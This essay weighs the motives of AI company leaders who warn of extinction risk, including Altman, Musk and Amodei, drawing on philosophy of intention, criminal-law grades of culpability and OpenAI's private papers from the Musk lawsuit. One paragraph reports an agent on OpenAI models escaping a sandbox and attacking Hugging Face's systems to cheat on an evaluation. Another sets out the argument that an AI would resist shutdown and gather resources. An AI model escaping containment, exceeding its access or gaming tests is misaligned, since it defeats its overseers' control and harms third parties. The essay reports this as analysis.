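# The motives of AI company leaders and AI risk advocates, and what they show about the risk

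## What is alleged, and what would count as evidence of a motive

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Several people who run or work at these companies say the technology could kill everyone, and they continue to build it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger also said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) under human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported Hubinger's figure alongside older ones. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for early work on neural networks, has estimated the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok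 models, has gone as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". People in the field call such a number a p(doom), meaning a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

These numbers are less reliable than they look, and they don't all measure the same thing, since Amodei's includes outcomes short of extinction. Hinton told CNN that anybody who offers such a probability "is really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Even as a guess, one in ten is an odd figure to hear from the people building the technology. Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence*, whose author doubts that AI will kill everyone, compares the situation to a neighbour who announces that his chemistry experiments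 could kill everyone in the apartment complex. He may be lying, but the announcement alone is reason enough to call the emergency services.

AI company leaders warn that AI is dangerous and keep building it. Some critics say this is because the leaders are greedy and the warnings are advertising, or a bid for favourable rules. Others say the leaders do not mind a catastrophe, or want one. Opponents make similar accusations against risk advocates outside the companies, meaning anyone who publicly argues that AI poses a severe danger.

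### What the warning claims

The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, breaks the case for the risk into three steps. It is possible to build a machine vastly better than people at the kinds of thinking that would help it take over the world. Someone could build it fairly soon. Unless its makers succeed in giving it goals that fit human welfare, it may develop different goals and put them first. The alignment problem is how to make an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend, and nobody has solved it for systems more capable than people.

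The argument rests on two older ideas. The first is that a highly intelligent system can have almost any final goal, including a silly one. The second is that almost any final goal gives a system reasons to stay switched on and gather resources. This would put it in conflict with people who want to switch it off or use those resources themselves, even if it hated no one. Häggström argues that the machine would not need a robot body, since it could use the internet and persuade or hire humans. He regards the timing as the step most open to reasonable debate.

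In everyday use, "doom" also covers people using AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure. The claim concerns future systems. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control.

### Four charges

An accusation of bad motive can mean at least four things in this dispute.

Some critics allege that the warnings are insincere and that people make them for money. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of rogue AI and civilisational disaster generate press and impress investors. The timing of Hubinger's post added to the suspicion. It came weeks before a planned share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and many readers took the post for either a blunder or fear marketing. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the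 AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies talk up future risks as a tactic, whereas most businesses in the last century responded to unwelcome evidence about their products by sowing doubt.

Some criticism that sounds like an accusation of insincerity is about the effects of warning about AI. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that extinction warnings can also promote the technology as extraordinarily powerful. A sincere warning could do that too. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) objects that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. That may well be true even if the executives believe what they say.

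The accusation can also be that the speaker believes the warning but puts money or ambition first. Häggström gives four explanations of the leaders' conduct and thinks all of them contribute: the thought that someone else will build the technology anyway, the belief that humanity is better off if one's own company builds it first, a macho confidence that "we can handle it", and short-term commercial incentives. Only the last is plainly about money. The second is, on its face, public-spirited, though very convenient for the person who believes it.

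A harsher accusation is that the speaker thinks the harm may come and is indifferent to it. The harshest is that the speaker wants it to come, for instance because they believe machine successors would be better than us.

| Charge | Believes the warning? | Attitude to the harm | What would support the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insincere | No | Expects none | Private papers that dismiss the danger |
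| Sincere but outweighed | Yes | Would prefer to avoid it | Safety work that stops where it threatens revenue or the lead |
| Indifferent | Yes | Gives it no weight | Refusal of even cheap precautions |
| Wants it | Yes | Aims at it | Plans that would count as failures if humanity survived |

A critic cannot consistently make all of these accusations against one person at the same time, because someone who privately thinks AI is harmless does not believe they are risking anyone's life.

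Belief comes in degrees, though, so a person can give a warning without either lying or fully meaning it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, discuss this in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suspect that many engineers and chief executives do not believe their own warnings "in a deep way". Such a person has heard the arguments, would look foolish to friends for dismissing them, and sounds visionary for repeating them, but has never really pictured the deaths. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as a guess, but if they are right about even some executives, it is too crude to classify those executives as either sincere or insincere.

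### Intending a harm, foreseeing it, accepting a risk of it

A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life intends the loss of the leg as a means, and may deeply regret it. The surgeon also foresees weeks of pain, but does not operate in order to cause it, and accepts a small risk that the patient will die during the operation. Philosophers have argued for centuries about how much these differences matter morally. The principle of double effect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces to Thomas Aquinas, sometimes permits causing a harm as a foreseen side effect when causing the same harm as a means to the same end would be wrong.

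In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, Duff tests whether an effect was intended by asking whether the action would have failed, at least in part, had the effect not come about. His example is Barrett, who blew a hole in a prison wall to free his friends and killed twelve people living nearby. The plan could have succeeded without any deaths, so Barrett did not intend them, even if he foresaw them. The same test applies to a company head who hopes to build superintelligence, sell it and live to enjoy the proceeds. That plan would not fail if everyone survived, so the company head does not intend extinction, even with a high p(doom).

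People can still be responsible for harm they did not intend. Duff holds that they must answer for side effects they expected and had reason to avoid. Barrett, for example, intended to explode the bomb *despite* the deaths. Acting out of greed does not much change how we describe the act. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), a man who is paid to pump water into a family's house keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. He poisons the family intentionally, even though he neither intends nor desires the harm.

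Those are cases of expected harm. The AI leaders' estimates mostly describe less likely harm, and Häggström's comparison fits them better. A taxi driver, annoyed at a rising drawbridge, proposes to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver neither wants nor expects a crash, but is accepting a risk on other people's behalf for a trivial gain. The case is harder to judge when the gain is larger. Häggström cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who named 2% as the highest extinction risk worth taking for advanced AI, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Even if that number is far too high, Aaronson has weighed the deaths.

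Someone who cares about a harm may still cause it, but unlike someone who doesn't care, they will have weighed it against their other aims. People who regret a harm tend to look for ways to reduce it. Michael Walzer, a political philosopher cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, goes further and argues that people who cause harm as a side effect must be willing to take on extra risk themselves, or give up some benefit, to keep the harm small.

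Outsiders judge intent less neutrally than the definitions suggest. For *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a short story about a company chairman who is told that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. He says he does not care at all about the environment and goes ahead. Of those who read this version, 82% said that he harmed the environment intentionally. Others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and 77% of them said that he did *not* help it intentionally. Participants' blame differed between the two versions even though the chairman's state of mind was the same. A second experiment, about a lieutenant and his soldiers, gave the same pattern. People who already disapprove of AI companies are therefore likely to feel a pull from "they accept the risk" towards "they mean to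 do it".

Criminal law has had to put these distinctions into workable grades. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute wrote for state legislatures, has four, and Antill, in *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability*, calls the scheme dominant in American criminal law. From most to least blameworthy:

- A person acts purposely if causing the result is their conscious object. A driver steers at a pedestrian.
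- A person acts knowingly if aware that the result is "practically certain". A driver ploughs through a packed crossing to escape the police.
- A person acts recklessly by consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. A driver races past a school, well aware of the children.
- A person acts negligently by failing to notice such a risk when they should have. A driver never sees the school signs.

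An estimate of 10% or 25% is far below practical certainty. Unless a company leader aims at extinction, the nearest grade is recklessness, and the dispute is then over whether the risk is "unjustifiable". Builders argue that someone less careful would otherwise do the work. Yudkowsky and Soares reply by citing the standards of other engineers, who generally aim to keep a bridge's chance of serious structural failure over fifty years below 1 in 100,000.

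On this scale, an executive who privately thinks the warnings are nonsense is at most negligent about the danger, because they are not consciously disregarding it. The charge of insincerity therefore implies the least fault for the deaths, even though it sounds the most cynical. Misleading investors would be a separate wrong.

### Evidence about motive, from weak to strong

Public remarks are the weakest evidence of motive because they often require no sacrifice, so an insincere speaker could make them as easily as a sincere one. An example is "We take safety extremely seriously" on a company website.

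*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows when cheap talk can be informative, using the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who does not. If Sally would enjoy a demanding job only if she is able, and an easy one only if she is not, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays enough more that she would prefer it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able either way, and the employer learns nothing from the claim. Whether a statement is informative therefore depends on whether a speaker who did not believe it would gain as much from making it.

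If fear attracts investors, a chief executive who thinks AI is harmless has as much reason to issue warnings as one who fears it. But warnings also carry risks for the company. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, and Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* describes founders who seem baffled when the public believes them. How far a warning counts as evidence of sincere belief depends on whether it helps or harms the company more, and that may differ between a company seeking investors and one facing a hostile legislature.

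Remarks from before the speaker had a stake are better evidence. The AI researcher David Krueger pointed out to a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that worries about extinction go back decades, well before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, so they cannot have begun as a corporate stunt. This doesn't settle whether a particular executive is sincere, and Krueger allowed that executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype their products. It is also hard to tell when a speaker's stake began. Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably end the world preceded OpenAI, but Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that such talk could already attract tens of millions of dollars from worried funders.

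Private documents, such as emails, diaries and board papers, rank higher because they were not written for the public. But the writer of an email may still have been trying to persuade its recipient, such as a co-founder or a prospective recruit.

The strongest evidence of a motive is a costly signal, an act that an insincere person would be unlikely to take because they would lose too much by it. An employee who gives up valuable shares in order to criticise the company freely sends such a signal. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), on how companies signal good intentions, offers a useful test called "fakeability", which is how easily a company can send a signal without doing what it stands for. A promise can also be a costly signal if breaking it would hurt whoever made it. But a costly act can have several motives. A company that delays a product may fear the product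 itself, or it may fear lawsuits.

### Interests and arguments

A conflict of interest exists when a person's private interest could distort a judgement that other people rely on. A chief executive who owns shares in an AI company and advises legislators on AI safety rules has one. That conflict is a good reason to check what the executive tells legislators. Someone who makes a circumstantial ad hominem argument rejects a claim because of the speaker's interests or conduct, without checking the evidence for it, as in "She sells AI, so her warnings about AI must be false."

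Claims about people's motives are easy to mix with claims about the risk itself. In *AI Risks* (Schneier on Security, 2023), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders advise readers to "look past the immediate claims and actions of the players", and they sort the AI debate into doomsayers, reformers and warriors, partly by motive. Their case against the doomsayers includes Elon Musk's reported views on who should have children and the movement's appeal to the disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. Neither has any bearing on whether engineers can control the goals of a very capable machine. They also cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who holds that the dangers will not arrive suddenly and that people will have time to change course. His argument is about AI and can be judged regardless of who makes it.

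## Public remarks that sound like acceptance of disaster

People who accuse AI company leaders of accepting catastrophe can quote the leaders themselves. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, once said that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Elon Musk said he would like to be alive to see what happens even if it is bad. Dario Amodei puts the chance of things going very wrong at one in four. Each remark could be a joke, resignation, a weighing of good against bad, indifference, or a wish for disaster, and the setting in which it was made helps to tell which.

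### Altman at the Airbnb conference

Altman made his remark in early June 2015, before OpenAI existed, when he was running Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups. Mike Curtis of Airbnb was interviewing him on stage at the company's Open Air conference. *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm* (Weinberger, 2015) lists the line among Altman's "choice thoughts", on the growing market for AI. In this version, Altman says AI "will probably most likely" end the world, but people will build great companies before it does.

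A second, longer wording circulates, in which AI will "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world" and the great companies are "created with serious machine learning". TechRadar's *AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world* prints both versions. The longer one includes verbal stumbles, so it is probably closer to what Altman said, and Weinberger's version looks like a tidied note. The "sort of" slightly weakens the prediction, but otherwise the two mean the same.

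Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* complains that people share Altman's line without its date or its second half, and argues that he was acknowledging a tension, not making a forecast. But "probably, most likely" is how people make forecasts. The date does matter, but the second half doesn't help him much, because an investor who mentions the end of the world and then moves on to the companies sounds worse than one who mentions only the end of the world.

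The rest of the interview is better evidence. Altman said that if he were Barack Obama he would commit "maybe $100 billion" to AI safety research and development, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, and noted that the sum was about ten thousand times larger than the institute's own grant programme. The $100 billion would have been public money, while the investment did cost Altman something, though investors also hope for a return.

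He also said that day that the whole economy was in a "mega-bubble", and that people would rather live beside a coal plant than a nuclear one because they fear "theatrical extreme risk" more than the slow, boring kind. He probably didn't mean that AI doom was theatrical too, though a hostile reader could take the remark that way, because he wanted $100 billion spent on that danger.

Altman had also written about the danger in a two-part blog post, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* dates to February 2015, four months before the interview. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". A machine pursuing some other goal might wipe people out without malice, he wrote, much as we kill bacteria when we wash our hands. He thought a good outcome was possible but "not the default case". In the second part, he asked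 governments to watch the companies doing the work, require safeguards such as keeping advanced systems on computers with no network connection, and pay for safety research. He thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially Dario", meaning Amodei.

TechRadar says that Altman "joked" at the conference, and Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, calls the line "at least partially in jest". They are right about the tone. The joke is that great companies are an absurd consolation for the end of the world, so it would be a mistake to read the line as a serious weighing of benefits against deaths. But Altman was joking about a danger he had described seriously and at length a few months earlier.

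Altman had drafted a scheme of regulation, which suggests that he was not indifferent to disaster and makes it even less likely that he wanted one. In the blog post he observed that evolution might leave humans behind, which would in a sense be "the system working as designed", but wrote that as a human he felt "we should fight it". He did list among the hopeful possibilities that machines might become "a descendent of humanity", and a critic could fairly ask what he meant. He also sounded somewhat resigned when he wrote that surviving such machines might not be possible, and within months he had co-founded a company to build them.

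### What Altman has said since

In January 2023, Altman said at a venture-capital event that the good case for AI was "so unbelievably good that you sound like a crazy person talking about it" and that the worst case was "lights-out for all of us". Fortune (2023) quoted both remarks, but Shin's list of Altman's fears, from later that year, includes only the second.

He still sounded worried through the spring. In May he signed the one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which he co-wrote that month, suggested an agreed limit on how fast frontier capability could grow each year. In June he said he lost the most sleep over the idea that OpenAI had already done "something really bad" by launching ChatGPT.

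By November Altman sounded more hopeful. Mollman (2023), in *What Sam Altman said about AI at a CEO summit*, reports a talk that Altman gave the day before OpenAI's board dismissed him. "I really think the world is going to rise to the occasion," he said. He said the AI tools of the day did not need heavy regulation, though far stronger ones might need "collective global supervision". He also described how awkward it was to tell people that something would become "really powerful and really scary" and that they should regulate it later.

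Altman's public remarks were more hopeful in 2024. In Stanford eCorner's *Smart AI and Society* (2024), an audience member asks whether the prospect of making something smarter than any human scares him. Altman answers that of course it does, and that it would be "a bad sign if it didn't scare me", but he thinks such tools will be "way more good than bad". That September he published an essay promising "massive prosperity", though he conceded that it would "not be an entirely positive story". According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says superintelligence is on the way* (2024), the AI critic Gary Marcus called the essay "a sales piece, not a work of science". In his blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) still put solving alignment first on the list of things to do, but wrote that most of the path ahead "is now lit".

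Over ten years, Altman went from calling a good outcome "not the default case" to expecting one. He explained in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) that things have "gone better than people thought". He may have honestly changed his mind, since ten years of building AI ought to teach a person something about it. But the head of a company that needs vast sums for computing would say the same thing whatever he believed. The change came after he acquired a stake in the technology, as we would expect under either explanation.

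In July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing, and got onto the internet. It attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Semafor quotes Altman calling this "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally" and saying that OpenAI had stopped training the model. Park (2026), in *Altman Calls for Pacing AI Development*, quotes him from the same period: "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", so that society has time to adjust to what the new systems can do. Park treats this as a reversal, because in 2023 Altman had said that an open letter calling for a pause was "missing most technical nuance". But OpenAI proposed a yearly limit on growth two months after that letter, so the reversal is smaller than it looks.

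The remarks did lead to some action. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company halted some aspects of training after the break-in. Two weeks is a short delay, and a company whose software has just attacked another firm has legal as well as moral reasons to be careful.

Altman was still optimistic after all this. Days after the break-in, he said on another podcast that the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses humans, had arrived and would be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that some people thought even the break-in was a marketing stunt. Altman also told his interviewer that much of the talk about safety was well-founded, but that a lot of it came from people who, perhaps half-consciously, "want to concentrate power".

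In September Altman said that from then on OpenAI would be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety", and declared the company to be "on team humanity". *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying that safety should not depend on what rivals do. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI* argues that the company was managing two audiences, with optimism for a public that had turned against AI and warnings for legislators, who find it harder to act against a firm that warns about its own products. This may well explain which message Altman stresses on a given day, but it doesn't show that either is insincere, because he was already giving both together in January 2023.

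Altman's plainest acceptance of harm on record came in October 2026. Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*, quotes him as saying that the world "should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". He is weighing good against bad here, on other people's behalf. But "some bad things" would be a strange way to refer to everyone's death, and a government that permits cars also accepts some bad things. Still, critics who want to show Altman explicitly accepting harm would do better to quote this remark than his 2015 joke.

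### Musk at the launch of Grok 4

Musk's remark comes from the livestreamed launch of Grok 4, a model made by his company xAI, on 9 July 2025. Metacast's *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025), an automatic transcript of the event, includes the context. Musk had just predicted an economy that would make the present one look like cavemen throwing sticks into a fire. He called this very exciting, then said that he had at times been worried and that it was somewhat unnerving to create an intelligence far greater than our own. He asked whether this would be bad or good for humanity and answered, "Most likely it'll be good." But he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because even then he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". A colleague then moved on to the shortage of hard problems for training.

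The wording is reliable. *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) and Scientific American (2025) quote the same closing words, and the transcript differs only in small slips.

Nothing in the passage suggests that Musk was joking, but he also did not say he wanted a bad outcome. He had just said that he expected a good one, and "at least" introduces a consolation for a result the speaker would not choose. Duff's test for intention supports the same reading, because a good outcome would not disappoint any hope he expressed.

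The most natural reading of "reconciled" is that Musk was resigned. Resignation makes sense for a bystander who cannot change the future, but it is jarring from Musk, who was presenting a product that he hoped would bring that future closer. He may have thought that others would build it anyway, though he did not say so there.

The possibility that Musk is indifferent to the risk is harder to dismiss. A few minutes earlier he had shown some concern, saying "we need to make sure that the AI is a good AI" and comparing the task to instilling values in a child genius who will one day outsmart its parents. But Hetzner points out that on the day before the launch Grok had been attacking Jews on X and calling itself "MechaHitler", and judges that Musk had put speed ahead of safety. Such conduct is stronger evidence of Musk's attitude than his remark about wanting to be alive.

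Musk's consolation is also oddly private: he would get to watch, whereas Aaronson's argument for tolerating a 2% risk was that AI might protect humanity from other dangers. The chance to watch would be a dreadful reason for building AI, worse than the taxi driver's five minutes. But Musk was describing how he had made his peace with a possibility, and people take comfort in many things that do not move them to act.

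### Amodei's one in four

At an Axios event in Washington on 17 September 2025, Jim VandeHei, the outlet's chief executive, asked Amodei for his p(doom). "I really hate that term," Amodei said, before giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Axios' *There's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly* (2025) notes that he had given the same figure before. Amodei also said that being realistic about the dangers was key to a good outcome, which suggests he was not resigned to a bad one.

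The two numbers add up to 100%, so they leave no room for AI to turn out moderately well or moderately badly. That suggests a rough division into two categories more than a careful forecast. VandeHei asked about AI destroying humanity, but TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* takes the answer to include badly misused AI and threats to the systems that societies depend on. If extinction is only one of several outcomes Amodei was counting, his estimate for extinction alone must be below 25%, and he did not say how far below.

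The same article says that Amodei gave the figure "blithely". Perhaps he did, but people who have discussed a danger for years learn to mention it calmly, so a calm voice on a conference stage is poor evidence of indifference. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said earlier that year that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high" and that he was optimistic anyway. Axios, describing the public alarm a year later, wrote that inside a lab a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce, just before take-off, that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

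The reading closest to Amodei's words is that he was weighing good against bad, since he gave both sides. But his case for building also depends on what the risk would be if Anthropic did not exist, which he did not say. To use invented numbers, if the risk without Anthropic would be 28%, Amodei can hold his 25% estimate and also believe that his company makes people safer. If it would be 20%, the same estimate is damning, because the company adds five percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe.

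### What such a remark can establish

A public remark can be good evidence that the speaker knew of a danger, even when it is poor evidence of what they wanted. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person is reckless only if they consciously disregard a risk. An executive who has said on stage more than once that the chance of catastrophe is 25% would struggle to claim later that he was unaware of the danger. He could say that he did not mean it, but he would then be admitting that he misled the public about an important matter.

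Remarks that commit the speaker to something are the most useful for judging whether an executive gave the danger enough weight. Altman's 2015 joke commits him to nothing, but he has also said that progress on safety will set OpenAI's pace, and people can compare that commitment with what the company releases and when.

For the other remarks, it helps to imagine someone else saying the same words. If a retired astronomer who owned no shares said that AI would probably be good, but that even if it wasn't he'd like to be alive to see it, most people would hear curiosity and perhaps some melancholy. The remark sounds sinister from Musk because he was launching Grok 4 when he made it. His audience already knew about the launch, and it is better evidence of the risk he was taking than the remark is.

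## OpenAI's private papers in the Musk lawsuit

In 2017, the people running OpenAI realized they needed far more money than donors would give them. They quarrelled by email and on calls over how to raise it and who would be in charge, and one of them, Greg Brockman, kept private notes. Founders rarely have to show such papers to anyone, but OpenAI's founders had to because Musk sued them. The papers are better evidence of motive than anything Altman or Musk has said on stage.

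### The accusation and the defence

Musk, Altman, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit, and Musk gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He left its board in February 2018, launched xAI in 2023 and sued in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman, who is now OpenAI's president, of taking a charity and using it to make themselves rich. He alleged that they "took advantage of Musk's altruism" and pretended to share his concerns, according to a summary by the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025). If those concerns included his fear of AI, he was accusing them of pretending to share that fear.

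Musk asked for up to $134 billion, payable to OpenAI's nonprofit arm rather than to him. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo OpenAI's conversion into a business. According to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers said that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit, that Musk had attached no conditions to his gifts, and that he had taken part in planning a for-profit arm. They also said he was suing to help xAI and had sued too late.

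OpenAI (2025) asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to decide the case without a trial. She refused in January 2026, and FindLaw's copy of her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* quotes many of the documents. The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April. Musk, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all testified, and lawyers gave closing arguments on 14 May. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers made clear early on that she did not want a debate about AI's dangers. Jurors therefore heard much more about who had wanted money and control than about whether anyone had feared AI.

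### Safety and control in the early papers

In 2015 the founders agreed that "safety should be a first-class requirement". They wanted a foundation to own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". They also wanted "someone other than Google" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. OpenAI's founding terms ruled out organising it "for the private gain of any person".

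Altman was publicly calling superhuman AI a threat to humanity that same year, so his private and public positions matched. This counts against the idea that he invented the fear later to sell a product. But Musk, who was very rich and worried about AI, took part in these discussions. A founder who cared nothing for safety and wanted Musk's money would have had good reason to agree with him.

A call in September 2017 is harder to dismiss. The founders were discussing whether to set up a company, and Sutskever said an ordinary company appealed to him less because it would not be "beholden" to the mission. He said one way to put the mission was "to minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI" ("ex risk" means existential risk). He was still talking to Musk, but he was using the danger as a reason to prefer one legal structure over another, which is more than a general expression of concern.

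### Brockman's diary

Brockman wrote his notes for himself, so he had no reader to persuade. Musk's lawyers called them a diary, while OpenAI calls them a journal. In September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit company, he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics". He also called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon".

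Brockman evidently wanted to be very rich. He also wanted to avoid working under Musk, and he listed that first. Anyone negotiating over shares has to think about what they might be worth, and we can't tell from the question what he would have given up to get the money. Still, he had helped to found an organisation that was not supposed to make anyone rich, and within two years he was working out how it might make him a billionaire. That November, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

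Other entries are about honesty. On 6 November 2017, after discussing OpenAI's future with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that they both "truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, but that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also wrote that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

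In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI published longer extracts and argued that Musk had picked out the worst lines. It has a point about the word "lie", because Brockman's next thought was that the "statement must be, right now we have these concerns", so he was working out what he could truthfully tell Musk. But OpenAI's post leaves out the $1 billion question and the line about making billions.

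The company also says that no one falsely told Musk they had accepted his terms, which included two more board seats for him and a promise by Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time. But they could have refused those terms and still misled Musk, a donor, about whether OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. In September, Altman had written to him, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" In January 2018, Brockman was still telling him that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit, because its "biggest tool is the moral high ground". Brockman had predicted that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end".

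That is serious evidence that they were not fully candid with Musk. It is weaker evidence of greed, since people also mislead donors to keep control of a project or to keep it going.

### The need for capital

The founders did have a reason unrelated to getting rich for wanting a for-profit company. In 2017 OpenAI's software beat a top professional at the video game Dota 2. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) describes the testimony about what followed. Sutskever told jurors that the win began the talk of a for-profit company, because "to make progress in AI, you need a big computer". Altman testified that Musk himself said, straight after the match, that they had to find a way to get much more capital.

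Musk's own emails support Altman on this. In 2018 he told the other founders that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." OpenAI's leaders had told him they would eventually need $10 billion. According to Brockman's notes, Musk replied that donors who saw that figure would "run to the hills".

If both sides are right about the cost, the decision to set up a for-profit company is weak evidence of motive, because a founder who feared that Google would build AGI first and a founder who wanted a fortune would both want one. The terms of the new company, and who would control it, are better evidence.

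### Musk's own bid for control

In the full notes of the September 2017 call, Musk asks how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is a "B-corp or C-corp or something", a C-corp being an ordinary company. His lawyers gave the court a different impression when they said he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". Musk also said on the call that they must "tell the story and not lose moral high ground". He and Brockman both saw OpenAI's charitable image as an asset.

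According to OpenAI, Musk said in these negotiations that he needed and deserved a majority of the shares. He said he wanted full control because he had suffered from lacking it before, and he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars. When succession came up, he talked about his children controlling AGI. This account is OpenAI's commentary, written during the lawsuit, and not an extract from the notes, but other evidence supports it. The judge's order records Musk's proposal that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she had also seen evidence in 2025 that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself.

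The document that best supports Musk's case is his email of 20 September 2017. In it he clearly stated what he thought he was paying for, telling the others to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit" and refusing to provide "free funding for you to create a startup". By OpenAI's account, the talks collapsed that month because the others would not give him absolute control.

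In his notes, Brockman also questioned Musk's sincerity. Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, had been asking Brockman how a nonprofit could raise billions, given that Musk would not risk his own fortune or give up on Mars. If Musk really thought AGI would come first and "change everything", Brockman wrote, "then why not?" He was treating Musk's willingness to make sacrifices as a test of his sincerity. Musk did give $38 million and kept paying OpenAI's rent until 2020, after he had left the board, but these were not large sacrifices for someone that rich.

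In February 2023, Altman texted Musk to say how much his public attacks hurt. Musk apologised but replied that "the fate of civilization is at stake" (Roytburg, 2026, *Musk vs. Altman*). Musk launched xAI the same year. He may still have meant what he said, since someone who thinks civilisation depends on AI has a reason to want to build it himself. He asked that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit arm, which shows that he wasn't after the money, at least not directly. But removing Altman and breaking up OpenAI's business would have helped xAI no matter who received the damages.

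Altman testified that he and the others had started OpenAI partly because they "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Two former board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, told the court about concerns over his truthfulness, so his testimony needs other evidence to support it. The 2017 papers provide some, because the founders refused to let Musk take control, but they would also have refused if they had simply wanted control for themselves.

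### From charity to business

Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet for a for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk answered neither. Days after Altman sent the draft announcement, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, which would pay investors and employees a "capped return". OpenAI moved all its staff and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new company.

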